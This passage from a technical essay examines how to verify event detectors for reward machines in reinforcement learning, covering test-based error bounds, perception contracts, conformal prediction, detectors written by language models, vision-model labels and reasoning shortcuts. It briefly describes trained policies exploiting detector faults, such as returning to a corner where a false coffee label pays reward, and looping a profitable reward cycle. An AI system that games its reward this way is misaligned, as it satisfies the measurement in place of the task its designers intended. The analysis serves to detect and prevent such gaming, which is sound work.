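If the strict detector raises no false alarms and the lenient one misses nothing, a trace that satisfies this formula contains exactly one real dose. With a classifier that outputs a probability, the two detectors could be thresholds at, say, 0.95 and 0.05. However, an ambiguous second reading makes the robot lose its reward for a correctly given dose. Both thresholds also depend on the classifier's accuracy, and it might assign a probability of 0.99 to a dose that the patient spat out.

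### What a clean test proves

For most detectors that a solver can't handle, "never" will have to become "rarely", and the evidence will come from testing. Suppose a detector raises no false alarm in 3,000 independent test steps. If its false-alarm rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% for any p above 0.1%. The test therefore bounds the rate at about 0.1% with 95% confidence. (A convenient approximation for n clean steps is 3/n.) Because errors accumulate over an episode, this bound is weaker than it sounds:

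| Clean test steps | Bound on false alarms per step | Bound on 500-step episodes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

A single false alarm in the 3,000 steps would raise the last figure in the first row to about 55%.

Treating steps as independent is a strong assumption here, because a robot is usually close to where it was a moment ago. A tester can avoid it by counting whole episodes. The 3,000 steps make up six episodes of 500 steps, and if none of the six has a false alarm, the upper bound on the share of episodes with one is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), also 39%. This calculation requires only that the episodes be independent, so the tester gets the same bound for episodes with a weaker assumption.

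Testing for missed events takes more steps, since only steps where an event really occurs count. If the robot breaks 30 decorations in 3,000 steps and the detector reports them all, the bound on the miss rate is 9.5%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 breakages without a miss. When the event is a hazard, misses are the errors the designer can't tolerate, so testers have to stage accidents, preferably in simulation.

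### Why the bound doesn't follow the policy

The error rate in a test is an average over the situations the test policy visits. If e(s) is the probability of an error in situation s and ρ(s) is how often the policy is in s, the rate is Σ ρ(s) e(s). Training doesn't change e, but it increases ρ wherever a false label earns reward.

In the earlier office example, the coffee detector fires in one empty corner, and the trained policy goes there in every episode. If a random policy visits that corner once in 10,000 steps, a test on 3,000 independent steps from that policy has a 74% chance of never including the corner. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show that the detector is reliable under the trained policy.

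Testing again with the trained policy gives a valid bound if the policy then stays fixed. If the test reveals the corner and the programmer repairs the detector, the robot has to train again, and the new policy may find another fault. Each round of training and testing needs fresh test data. For 95% confidence in the results of up to ten rounds together, a designer can test each round at 99.5% confidence, which takes about 77% more steps per round.

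### Contracts for perception

Researchers who verify camera-equipped vehicles have adapted assume-guarantee reasoning to learned components. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a perception contract, which assigns each true state a set of permitted outputs. The contract requires conformance, meaning that the perception system's output is always in the permitted set, and correctness, meaning that the controller keeps the vehicle safe for every output in that set. An analyst can prove correctness from the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, but can usually support conformance only with data.

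Miao and colleagues reverse the contract because the true state is unknown at run time. A neural network estimates the set of states that could have produced the output, and the controller acts as if the riskiest of them were true. This is a one-sided rule for quantities such as distance. The controller may treat a distant car as close, but it doesn't treat a close car as distant if conformance holds.

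The tests used a simulated car that had to follow another car and stay in its lane, with three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations were safe. With the learned perception system, 45 led to a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of these safe and added 2.8% to the driving time on average. In the logs of the other 12, the true state had fallen outside the estimated set. These failures don't contradict the safety theorem, because its conformance assumption was false in those cases. On test data, conformance held for only 91.2% of the samples.

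*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) attaches a probability to this kind of assumption using conformal prediction, which needs no model of the errors. In its simplest form, the analyst records 99 complete episodes, notes the largest perception error in each, and takes the 95th smallest of those values. The largest error in a new episode will be at or below that value with probability at least 95%. Errors within an episode can depend on each other, because each episode counts as one sample.

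Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) warn in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, an earlier version of this work, that a single error bound for all situations can make the final safety guarantee drastically conservative. Perception errors often depend on the state, for example when images blur at high speed. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions, each with its own error bound and its own share of the permitted 5% failure probability. A second program then computes every state the system could reach if the errors stay within the bounds. If none of these states is unsafe, the system is safe for the whole episode with probability at least 95%.

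In their two case studies, a Mountain Car with camera input and a small racing car with LiDAR, the computed sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than with an earlier method whose bounds varied by time step. The guarantee has several conditions:

- The analyst knows the system's dynamics and the controller.
- The recorded episodes include the true states.
- The episodes are independent and start from the same distribution as future ones.
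- The same fixed controller produced all of them.

The last condition is a serious obstacle for reinforcement learning, where the policy is the controller and changes throughout training. The 2026 paper *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* also requires calibration and future episodes to come from the same closed-loop process. A conformal bound can therefore support claims about a finished policy, but not about the labels used to train it.

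For a finished policy, such a bound could supply the error limit that the solver in the previous section had to assume. The decoration guard there extended 0.2 beyond the decoration's cell on each side, on the assumption that the position estimate is never off by more than 0.2. If calibration episodes show that the error stays within 0.2 throughout an episode with probability at least 95%, then with the same probability the guard fires every time the robot enters the cell. Combined with the proof that the machine gives no reward from a decoration label onward, this means that in at least 95% of episodes in the building, the robot receives no reward after stepping on a decoration. If the policy trains further or the lighting changes, someone has to record new calibration episodes.

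## Do language and vision models solve the labeling problem?

Instead of writing detectors by hand, programmers can have a language model write the code, ask a vision model about each image, or train a network on examples. Each option can save work but also changes what an analyst has to check.

### Detectors written by a language model

*ARM-FM* starts from a task description in plain English and a picture of the environment. One language model, the generator, writes a reward machine, and a second, the critic, lists the errors in it. After several rounds, the generator writes a Python function for each event on the machine's transitions, and a critic reviews these functions too. A person can take the critic's place in any round.

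Most of the published detectors are short and readable. For example, `has_key` checks whether the agent is carrying an object of type "key". In a task called UnlockToUnlock, the agent has to get through two locked doors to reach a goal room, and this function detects its arrival:

```python
def entered_goal_room(env):
    return env.agent_pos[0] < 5
```

The function tests whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid rather than looking for a room, so it is correct only if those columns contain the goal room and nothing else. A comment in the published code calls this an "example check", which suggests a placeholder. The instructions to both the generator and the critic forbid comments, so the review also missed an easily spotted violation.

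Once both doors are open, the machine gives 0.3 for `entered_goal_room` and 1 for `got_ball`, and either event takes it to its final state. If the ball is in the goal room, the agent enters first, so it receives 0.3 and never the 1. A label containing both events satisfies two guards with different rewards. An analyst can find this overlap without reading the detectors, but has to read them to see which event comes first.

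The agent still learned the UnlockToUnlock task almost perfectly. During training, it also received the environment's own reward for reaching the goal, so its success is weak evidence that each detector identifies the event it is named for. In another task, `opened_red_door` is true only while the agent stands in the open doorway, which is later than the name suggests.

The text format for these machines allows only one event name per transition, with no "and" or "not", so the generator has to put that logic into the code, as in `on_purple_door_and_not_has_key`. It also writes `has_key` and `not_has_key` as separate functions, so a tool that treats propositions as uninterpreted symbols can't detect that one is the negation of the other. Allowing Boolean guards on transitions would fix this.

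People intervened in three of the environments. In one, the reward machine had no transition for dropping a key. In another, it gave too few intermediate rewards. In the robot manipulation tasks, its rewards led the robot to grasp an object without moving it. All three interventions changed the machine rather than a detector. The detectors may have been good enough, or people may have found the machine easier to criticize.

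Even so, the published machines contain errors that the automaton checks described earlier would catch. The robot manipulation machine gives 0.20 for approaching an object and 0.40 for grasping it, and takes away 0.40 when the robot lets go and the machine returns to its initial state. Each round earns a net 0.20. With γ = 0.99, repeating these three labels forever earns about 6.9 from the machine, while finishing the task directly earns about 2.8. *ARM-FM* states that none of its machines has a profitable cycle, and its proof that the extra rewards preserve the optimal policy depends on this.

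The reward machine for mining a diamond in a Minecraft-like world uses a state that it never declares. It also lists the rewards for stone, iron and diamond under transitions that don't exist, so taken literally, it rewards only wood. The agent still learned the whole sequence, so the training program may have handled the rewards differently.

Generated code doesn't shrink the unverified part of the reward. It moves the work from writing detectors to reviewing them, and the code stays as easy to inspect as before. Detectors could even become easier to verify, since a check like `env.agent_pos[0] < 5` is already a formula that a solver can handle. Programmers use Python largely for convenience, which matters less when a model writes the detectors, so they could ask the model for formulas wherever possible and allow Python only for the rest.

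### What a language-model judge can establish

*ARM-FM* also reports a larger study with 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, which builds grid tasks from a formal list of goals and rules. Open-source models of different sizes wrote the machines and the detectors without human correction, and another language model, a version of Qwen3, judged whether they were correct. Larger models did better. Mistral-Small produced valid machines more reliably than correct detectors.

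A judge like this can detect a missing function, a misspelled event or a test for the wrong color. But the judge is also a learned detector and makes errors of its own. If it accepted every correct program and half of the incorrect ones, and accepted 80% of programs overall, only 60% would actually be correct. Someone would have to check a sample of programs by hand to estimate the judge's error rates.

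Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores if the judge is equally strict with all of them. It may not be, because it belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest generators. The result for Mistral-Small also depends on the judge being as strict about reward machines as about code. That result is still plausible, because a valid machine mainly has to follow the format and the order of the task, while a detector has to use the simulator's objects and coordinates correctly.

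A better test was possible because XLand-MiniGrid has its own code for checking goals. `AgentNearUpGoal(a)` tests whether object a is one tile above the agent, while `TileNearUpGoal(a, b)` tests whether b is one tile above a, so a is the upper one in the first goal and the lower one in the second. A generated detector could easily reverse these positions, and a judge could easily miss the error. Running the detector and the simulator's own test on thousands of random grids would expose it. This works only where a trusted test already exists, and a designer who has one has the least need for a generated detector.

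### Asking a vision model whether the drawer is open

Some tasks give the agent only images, so a Python function has no coordinates to compare. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. In the paper's grid and robot environments, the model receives a description of the scene, one example image where the proposition is true, one where it is false, and a question such as "Is the drawer open?"

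The question put to the model is easier to read than code, but it doesn't define which images will get a yes. It is also only part of the labeling function. Querying the model at every training step would take too long, so the researchers have it label recorded images in advance and train a small neural network on its answers. For the robot, the model labels only every tenth image, and a program fills in the labels between them. The small network supplies the labels when the policy runs.

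In a third environment, where an agent picks up boxes and balls in a 3D room, the model receives a whole episode at once and identifies when each object disappears, so its labels can depend on later images. The small network has to reproduce these labels from two consecutive images, so its own labels depend only on a single step.

The robot environment contains a drawer, a window, a lock for each, and a cube. The table compares the vision model's accuracy with that of a detector that always answers "no":

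| Proposition | Vision model | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 98.3% | 48.2% |
| Window unlocked | 97.0% | 45.5% |
| Drawer open | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Window fully open | 59.0% | 63.9% |
| Cube in the drawer | 99.3% | 83.0% |

For the window, the model is right less often than a detector that always gives the same answer. It outputs yes for 40% of the images where the window is fully open and about 30% of those where it isn't, so its answer is very weak evidence of whether the window is fully open. For the drawer, it detects 90% of the open cases but also labels a closed drawer as open about a third of the time.

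The high accuracy for the cube depends partly on an assumption in the scene description that a cube the model can't see is in the drawer. This is reasonable in this simulator, where the cube is either on the floor or in the drawer. The same assumption would cause false labels in a kitchen where a cup can fall behind the cabinet, but a reviewer can find it because it is written in the prompt.

### Machines from sentences

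Parac, Ardon and colleagues also had a language model write the propositions and reward machine ten times for each of their 12 tasks. In 114 of the 120 runs, the generated machine was trace-equivalent to one written by an expert. The other six were malformed, for example because two guards overlapped. These failures are fairly harmless because a program can reject such machines automatically.

The equivalence test compares the minimal accepted label sequences only up to a length of 15, although exploring all pairs of states would determine equivalence for machines this small. The language model may also choose different propositions from the expert, such as "red circle" where the expert uses "red" and "circle". The same model translates between the two vocabularies, so a translation error could affect the result. The test uses no images, so it can't show whether a detector recognizes a red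 circle.

Success also depended on the prompt. The model succeeded in all 120 runs when it was given the expert's propositions and told to write a separate machine for each independent sub-task. When it had to write a single machine for the whole task, it failed every time on three of the four robot tasks.

For policy training, however, Parac, Ardon and colleagues used propositions and reward machines written by experts. This makes it easier to measure the effect of wrong labels, because the machine is known to be right. It also means their success rates don't measure the full process from a sentence to a trained policy, where errors in the machine and the labels could combine.

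### What wrong labels cost

The hardest robot task to label is closing the drawer and the window and then locking both. It is the only task that requires detecting a closed drawer and a closed window. The trained policy succeeded in 53% of episodes with labels from the vision model, compared with 97% with true labels.

The same vision-based reward led to 92% success with a different learning algorithm, so bad labels alone don't explain the 53%. But the second algorithm did worse on both tasks with the cube, so it isn't a general solution. Parac, Ardon and colleagues don't report its results with true labels, so it's unclear how much the wrong labels still reduce its success rate.

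On the other three robot tasks, policies trained with the vision model's labels did as well as those trained with true labels, even when a task required opening the window. This depended on a more elaborate machine-state belief, which uses knowledge of which labels are plausible in each machine state:

| Robot task | Labels taken as correct | Independent belief updating | Belief with plausible labels | True labels |
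|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The method assigns a low probability to labels that should be impossible. A locked drawer can't open, for example, so a report that it is open counts for little while the machine state says it is locked. The labels for the locks are accurate, and they compensate for the poor labels for the drawer and the window. (The comparison changes two things at once, because the two simpler methods also used machines without the extra states for unlocking.)

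In an example from the grid environment, every object has a color and a shape. Suppose each detector catches 90% of events and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. If the detectors report "red" but no shape, the belief that the agent has reached a red object is only 0.06. If they also report "circle", that belief rises to 0.84.

The analyst must also check the knowledge about which labels are plausible. In the medicine drawer example, this includes the assumption that the drawer opens only after someone has unlocked it. If the latch is loose enough for the drawer to open slightly while locked, the method will tend to reject a correct detection. Experts wrote this knowledge for the policy experiments, although a language model reproduced their version in 119 of 120 attempts.

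The vision model reduces the need for true labels but does not eliminate it. The belief also depends on how often each detector misses an event or raises a false alarm, and the researchers estimated these rates by comparing the predictions with true labels on some of the trajectories. True labels are easy to get in a simulator, but for a real robot, someone would have to label recordings by hand. The researchers also used the simulator to test versions of each policy and choose the best one.

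### Adding errors on purpose

The vision model's labels were almost perfect in the grid environment, so Parac, Ardon and colleagues started there from true labels and flipped each one at random with a fixed probability. In the ordering task, the agent has to visit six objects, all the red ones before the blue ones and the blue ones before the green ones. In the safety task, it has to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order and avoid triangles. The table shows the success rates:

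| Labels flipped | Ordering, labels taken as correct | Ordering, belief | Safety, labels taken as correct | Safety, belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

With five propositions and a flip rate of 2%, about one step in ten has at least one wrong label. If the program treats every label as correct, the machine ends up in a wrong state in 46% of the ordering episodes. Independent belief updating did worse on this task, with no successes at flip rates of 2% or above.

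The belief doesn't require exact error rates, and assuming half the true rate made no noticeable difference. But when the method assumed that 10% of labels were wrong and only 5% were, the success rate on the ordering task fell from 0.52 to 0.

These errors were random, so a policy can't learn to seek them out. The vision model's errors about the window probably depend on the image, which means they can recur in the same situations. The robot policies learned only from a fixed set of recordings. They might have come to prefer situations mislabeled in those recordings, but they couldn't discover new ones during training. The researchers trained policies through live interaction only in the grid, where the small network made almost no errors. Their experiments therefore don't test what happens when a policy can explore freely and its reward comes from a poor vision model.

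Replacing code with a vision model makes the unverified part of the system larger and harder to inspect. An analyst can read the questions given to the model, but can't work out from its weights when it will output yes. The main evidence of its reliability is its measured error rate on each proposition, which supports only statistical claims. But for images without usable coordinates, it may not be possible to write a detector that an analyst can read.

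### Detectors learned from labeled trajectories

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* learns its detectors from labeled trajectories. According to Parac, Ardon and colleagues, a designer chooses the propositions, and the system treats the trained network's predictions as correct when it updates the reward machine. New tasks that use the same propositions need no new labels.

It also learns a value for each proposition, which estimates how close the agent is to making it true. It takes the smaller value for a guard with "and" and the larger value for a guard with "or". Combining values this way makes the learned parts reusable but can mislead the agent. Suppose a red circle and a green triangle are each two moves away, and the only red triangle is six moves away. With γ = 0.9, "red" and "triangle" each have the value 0.9, so the estimate for "red and triangle" is also 0.9. The correct value is 0.9⁵,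 or about 0.59. Parac, Ardon and colleagues found that this overestimate can produce a misleading reward signal in their system, which combines values in the same way.

In the grid environment, a network trained on the vision model's labels led to policies as good as those from a network trained on true labels. This is encouraging for simple images, but the example of the robot's window shows that the result doesn't hold everywhere.

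When a network is trained on labeled examples, those examples define "drawer open" instead of code. A reviewer can inspect them and dispute individual labels, such as the label for a drawer that is open by a centimeter, but can't tell from them how the network will classify an unfamiliar drawer. The labels also determine which network output stands for which proposition, which isn't guaranteed when the training data contains only outcomes.

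### When swapped meanings fit every outcome

It is much easier to record whether each episode succeeded than to label every step. Neural reward machines let the system infer from those outcomes which propositions held at each step, by using a probabilistic version of the automaton. The predicted reward then changes smoothly with the detectors' outputs, so ordinary neural-network training can correct the detectors when the prediction is wrong. Parac, Ardon and colleagues cite *Visual Reward Machines* (Umili and colleagues, 2023) as a design with a probabilistic automaton.

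Suppose a robot must collect coffee and mail, in either order, and take both to the office. An untrained network has to decide which of two places has the coffee and which has the mail. Let a be the probability that it assigns to "coffee" at the first place and b the probability at the second, with "mail" as the only alternative. Assume that it already recognizes the office. If the robot visits both places and then the office, the predicted reward is

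a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

The actual reward is 1. The prediction is correct if a = 1 and b = 0, which is the right answer when the coffee is at the first place. It is equally correct if a = 0 and b = 1, which swaps the two meanings. More episodes don't help:

| What the robot does | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Reward with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets coffee, then mail, then goes to the office | {coffee}, {mail}, {office} | {mail}, {coffee}, {office} | 1 |
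| Gets mail, then coffee, then goes to the office | {mail}, {coffee}, {office} | {coffee}, {mail}, {office} | 1 |
| Gets only coffee, then goes to the office | {coffee}, {office} | {mail}, {office} | 0 |
| Gets only mail, then goes to the office | {mail}, {office} | {coffee}, {office} | 0 |

The swapped detectors predict every reward correctly, including in new episodes. The machine's guards are deterministic and complete, and a proof that every reward follows a coffee label is valid. The trained robot still does its job. The error appears only when someone compares a label with what is in front of the robot, or reuses the detectors. If the next task is to deliver only coffee, the robot will bring the mail and receive the full reward.

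Researchers who combine neural networks with logic call this a reasoning shortcut, because the system predicts the right outcomes from the wrong concepts. Formally, the data doesn't identify the grounding. If each step in this example has one of the four labels {coffee}, {mail}, {office} and {}, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to map true labels to reported ones. Only the correct mapping and the swap give the right reward on every label trace.

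An analyst can find such swaps from the automaton alone by exchanging two propositions in every guard and testing whether the new machine is equivalent to the old one. If it is, the analyst cannot distinguish the two propositions with any amount of outcome data from this task. In the original coffee task, exchanging "coffee" and "office" gives a different machine because the order matters. The analyst can therefore infer the right assignment from outcomes, but only if the episodes include both orders.

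*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* addresses a related problem, in which the algorithm's only input is an expert's behavior. The paper calls the problem ill-posed because several machines can fit the same behavior. In one example, a robot carries objects from a pickup point to a drop-off point in a 4 by 4 grid. With histories of up to three steps, more than 150,000 combinations of machine and labeling function fit the expert's behavior. With histories of up to nine steps, 12 remained, differing only in their names.

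More data can therefore remove almost all of the ambiguity, but a person still has to look at each group of cells and name it, for example as the pickup point. This takes a moment on a grid of 16 cells and much longer for groups of camera images. The algorithm also requires a finite set of states, a known model of the environment and exact knowledge of the expert's policy.

An agent can also perform well without having learned the full reward machine. Hyde and Santos had an agent infer a machine from observed rewards in the office task with coffee and mail. The agent performed optimally, but in some runs its machine covered only one of the two valid orders, which takes fewer states.

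Learning from outcomes makes the unverified part harder to see than the other methods do, because even the names of the propositions may be wrong. A little extra data can fix this. In the example, one correctly labeled visit to the coffee, or one successful episode of a task that requires only coffee, would rule out the swap. Generated code and vision models largely avoid this problem because the request includes the proposition's name. A vision model may be wrong about whether the drawer is open, but it is unlikely to consistently confuse "drawer" with "window".

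### Separate detectors or one judge for the whole task

A designer could also give a vision model the full task description and ask whether the robot has succeeded. Parac, Ardon and colleagues tried this, and their reward machine with separate detectors did better on all 12 tasks, even when its detectors were poor. In the grid, the agent visited a red, a green and a blue triangle in order every time with the reward machine, but only 14% of the time when the vision model judged the whole task. For closing and locking the drawer and the window, the success rates were 53% and 9%.

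The improvement may come more from the machine's memory than from simpler questions. In a smaller experiment, a vision model estimated progress toward "a red object or a triangle". Asking about the two goals separately was about as accurate as asking about both at once. For "a triangle, then a circle", the correlation between estimated progress and the actual order of the images rose from 0.54 to 0.99 when the researchers used the triangle detector to split each episode into two stages.

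Separate detectors also let an analyst see which labels are unreliable. The error rates show that the window labels are nearly useless and the cube labels are good, so an engineer can replace the window detector and keep the reward machine and all the other detectors.

A task can also mix different kinds of detectors. On a real robot, switches could detect the state of the locks, and position sensors could measure how far open the drawer and the window are. The guards on these readings would be simple comparisons that a solver can check. The robot would then need the vision model only for the cube.
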